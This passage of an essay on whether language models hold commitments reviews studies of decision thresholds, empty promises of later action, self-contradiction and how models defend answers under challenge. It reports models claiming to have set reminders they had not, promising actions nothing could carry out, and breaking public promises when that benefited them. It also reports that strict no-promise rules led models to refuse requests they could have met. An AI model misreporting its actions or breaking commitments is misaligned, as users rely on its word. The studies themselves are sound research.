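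Sun and colleagues also told the models how much worse to consider a missed case than a false alarm. Suppose a model acts as if a missed case were 2.3 times as bad, and a doctor tells it to use a ratio of 9. If its decisions then imply a ratio of 5, its threshold has dropped from 0.3 to about 0.17, still above the 0.1 the doctor wanted. The model will still give the wrong answer for a patient whose probability is 0.14. In the study, the ratios usually moved in the right direction, but they often stopped short or went too far, and they sometimes moved the wrong way. GPT-5's moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Sun and colleagues' summary, that models tend to revert to their own preferences, slightly understates how well the models did.

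Models can give very consistent answers when researchers ask directly which of two outcomes they prefer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to each of seven models' answers on each of four subjects, such as countries and policies, and the rankings predicted 94% of further answers on average. But the paper is about a gap between such rankings and what the models do. According to *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), other researchers have found that models' choices can change with the order of the options, the way of asking, or the persona the model has adopted. Such a ranking may therefore predict little beyond a model's answers to more questions of the same type.

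### Promises that nothing can carry out

A user asks a chatbot to remind her about the rent tomorrow, and it replies that it will. Unless it has a scheduling tool, the chatbot won't send the reminder, because it doesn't run again until somebody writes to it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for promises of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out. The runtime is the software that runs the agent and determines whether it will run again without a new message. Anyone who knows how the agent is set up can identify an empty commitment as soon as the agent makes it.

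One study gave four small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and remembered preferences. With no tools, and no information about whether they would run again, the models failed in 45.9% of their responses. They made an empty promise in 37.2% and claimed to have already done something they hadn't, such as setting a reminder, in another 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model, failed in 4.4%, and mostly declined openly or told the user how to get the result some other way.

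The 45.9% figure probably overstates how often this happens in practice. Tang and colleagues wrote more than half of the requests themselves, and the models failed on these about twice as often as on requests taken from recorded commands to voice assistants. They also used GPT-6.1 Sol to classify the responses, including its own, and it sometimes labeled a response an empty promise when human annotators did not. After allowing for all such false alarms, they still estimate that the small models failed at least 31.5% of the time.

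Giving the models a scheduling tool reduced the failure rate to 14.8% but introduced a new failure, in which the model made a promise that required the tool without using it. This happened in 7.6% of the cases where a promise required the tool, excluding replies that mainly asked for more details. Bratman's demand for means-end coherence applies almost word for word. An agent that intends to remind somebody tomorrow, and can do so only by setting a reminder now, must set it now.

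Tang and colleagues also tried telling the models what they could and couldn't do after a conversation ended. This cut the failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0% when the models had no tools, but made no difference when they had the scheduler. Explicitly ordering the models never to promise anything they hadn't scheduled worked better, but they then refused more requests that they could have met.

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a person cannot form an intention that he knows he will not act on, but a language model can produce the words of a promise whether or not it has any intention to keep it. The words are therefore a poor guide to what the model will do, and an observer could predict this better from how the agent is set up. A promise to send a reminder still gives the user a reason to rely on it and to complain if it doesn't come.

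### Keeping to a rule or a premise

Other researchers have tested models on commitments the models could have kept. Tang and colleagues cite work in which agents agreed to follow a procedure and violated it in the same turn, failed to carry out a delayed intention when the time came, or broke public promises when doing so benefited them.

*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* pairs questions about opinions with questions about what to do, and finds that models' answers to the two often conflict. In one pair, a model might agree that all children should have to finish their education before they start work, and then, as a school careers counsellor, advise a struggling pupil on how to find a job early. Some of these conflicts are open to dispute, since a counsellor could favour changing the law and still give a pupil the best advice under the present one.

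*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a game of twenty questions in which the model must secretly choose an item from a list and keep to it while a user asks yes-or-no questions. The design distinguishes two failures. The model may contradict itself, for example by answering that its item is an animal and later that it is a mineral. Or it may stay consistent without having an item in mind, by making up each answer to fit the earlier ones. One could test for the second failure by copying the conversation halfway through and asking the model to name the item in each copy. If it named different items, all consistent with the answers so far, it would have been keeping to its earlier answers but not to a chosen item.

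Frontier models seem to rarely contradict themselves openly, at least on questions that are neither ambiguous nor matters of indifference. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions several times and found that contradictions were rare in frontier models but common in models that researchers had trained further on a narrow task, including on questions about AI safety and about themselves. Studies of how these further-trained models "think" may therefore not tell us much about ordinary ones.

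### Can a language model accept a claim?

For Cohen and Bratman, accepting a claim means taking it as given in one's reasoning, in some or all contexts. There is good evidence that capable models can do something like this. GPT-5.5 reliably acted on probabilities that Sun and colleagues gave it when it could reason, and GPT-5.6 Terra stayed close to the thresholds that Smolin and Wilder set. GPT-5 also acted on a probability it had stated itself when that probability was in the prompt. The claim may lose its influence after the conversation ends, but this is compatible with acceptance, because Bratman's agents, like lawyers, can accept a claim in one context and drop it in the next.

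Researchers can test whether a model has a policy of relying on a claim or is only influenced by it, as it would be by any text in its prompt. An agent that treats a claim as given should use it in different kinds of calculations, draw the consequences that it recognises, and stop relying on it when told to drop it. A sceptic could still say that a model is only being influenced, but that objection is much stronger for Qwen3.8-27B, which by one method rejected both a claim and its negation in two of five pairs, than for a model whose 13 decisions about a case all fit one credence.

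Lance requires more, since he thinks anyone who accepts a claim must defend it against legitimate challenges or lose the right to rely on it. In a third experiment, Pal and colleagues challenged models' answers with remarks such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect", and recorded whether the models changed them. They scored each model from −1 to 1 on how consistently higher confidence in an answer went with sticking to it more often. GPT-4o scored 0.84 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. On one set of factual questions Llama scored −0.89, meaning that the more confident it was in an answer, the more likely it was to give it up. Telling the models to stick to confident answers and be flexible about the rest generally raised their scores a little.

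*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* defends the standard behind such scores. How stubborn a model should be may depend on the task and the user, but on average it should not defer more often when it is more confident. That is reasonable to want from an adviser, and a user who knows a model's score can better predict how it will respond to an objection. But the score doesn't measure acceptance in Lance's sense. A model could get a perfect score while giving up nearly all its answers, or without offering any reasons for the ones it kept. Lance's scientist undertakes to defend a theory in which she has a credence of only 0.4, so how firmly somebody should defend a claim need not depend on how probable they find it. The experiment also challenged models with only a bare denial. A better test would mix good and bad objections and check whether the model answered the bad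 ones and gave way to the good ones.

Even a model that passed this test might only be disposed to behave like someone with commitments. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) takes this worry seriously in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, he holds that a person with a commitment must be prepared to criticise herself, or accept criticism from others, when she fails to live up to it, and to try to do better. No disposition amounts to a commitment, not even a disposition to acquire another disposition. For example, a person may be disposed to become addicted to social media without thinking that she ought to be.

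However, Fleig-Goldstein thinks that behaviour can show that a system has a commitment, even though the commitment isn't a disposition. His test is whether, when the system's resources change, it switches to a more suitable way of thinking and so keeps pursuing its aim as well as those resources allow. Suppose a model is committed to giving accurate diagnoses, and an engineer cuts the amount of reasoning it can do. It might start deferring on the difficult cases, or it might go on answering everything and make more mistakes. Only deferring would be evidence of the commitment. The more severe the restrictions a system can adjust to well, the stronger its commitment. On this view, GPT-5.5's worse decisions without reasoning do not show that it lacked a commitment to following the user's costs. To find out, we would need to know whether it did as well as possible under that restriction.

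An advantage of the proposal is that it doesn't require finding beliefs or desires inside the network, which Fleig-Goldstein expects to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. It is also compatible with Lance's view that a person can accept a claim without any conscious state of accepting it. But a follower of Lance could object that it tests for competence rather than commitment. If a system adjusted its methods perfectly in pursuit of an aim but could not explain why it had relied on a certain claim, she would not yet say that it had undertaken a commitment.

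It is also unclear who would have undertaken the commitment. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five separate times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So two conversations with the same model can produce different credences, and if a user challenges a claim in a new conversation, the reply may be based on reasoning that never led to the claim. A person who fails to defend a claim loses standing she wanted to keep, and she remembers the argument the next day. If a model drops a claim under challenge on Monday and repeats it to another user on Tuesday, it suffers no penalty from the first user's objection.

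Developers could change some of this with a shared memory or further training, which might give an objection lasting effects. Until they do, a patient who wants to know why a clinic's model gave her the all-clear has to ask the clinic. A doctor there can find out which probability and utilities the model used and check whether the evidence supports them. If the doctor can't defend them, the clinic, not the model, loses the right to rely on the result.
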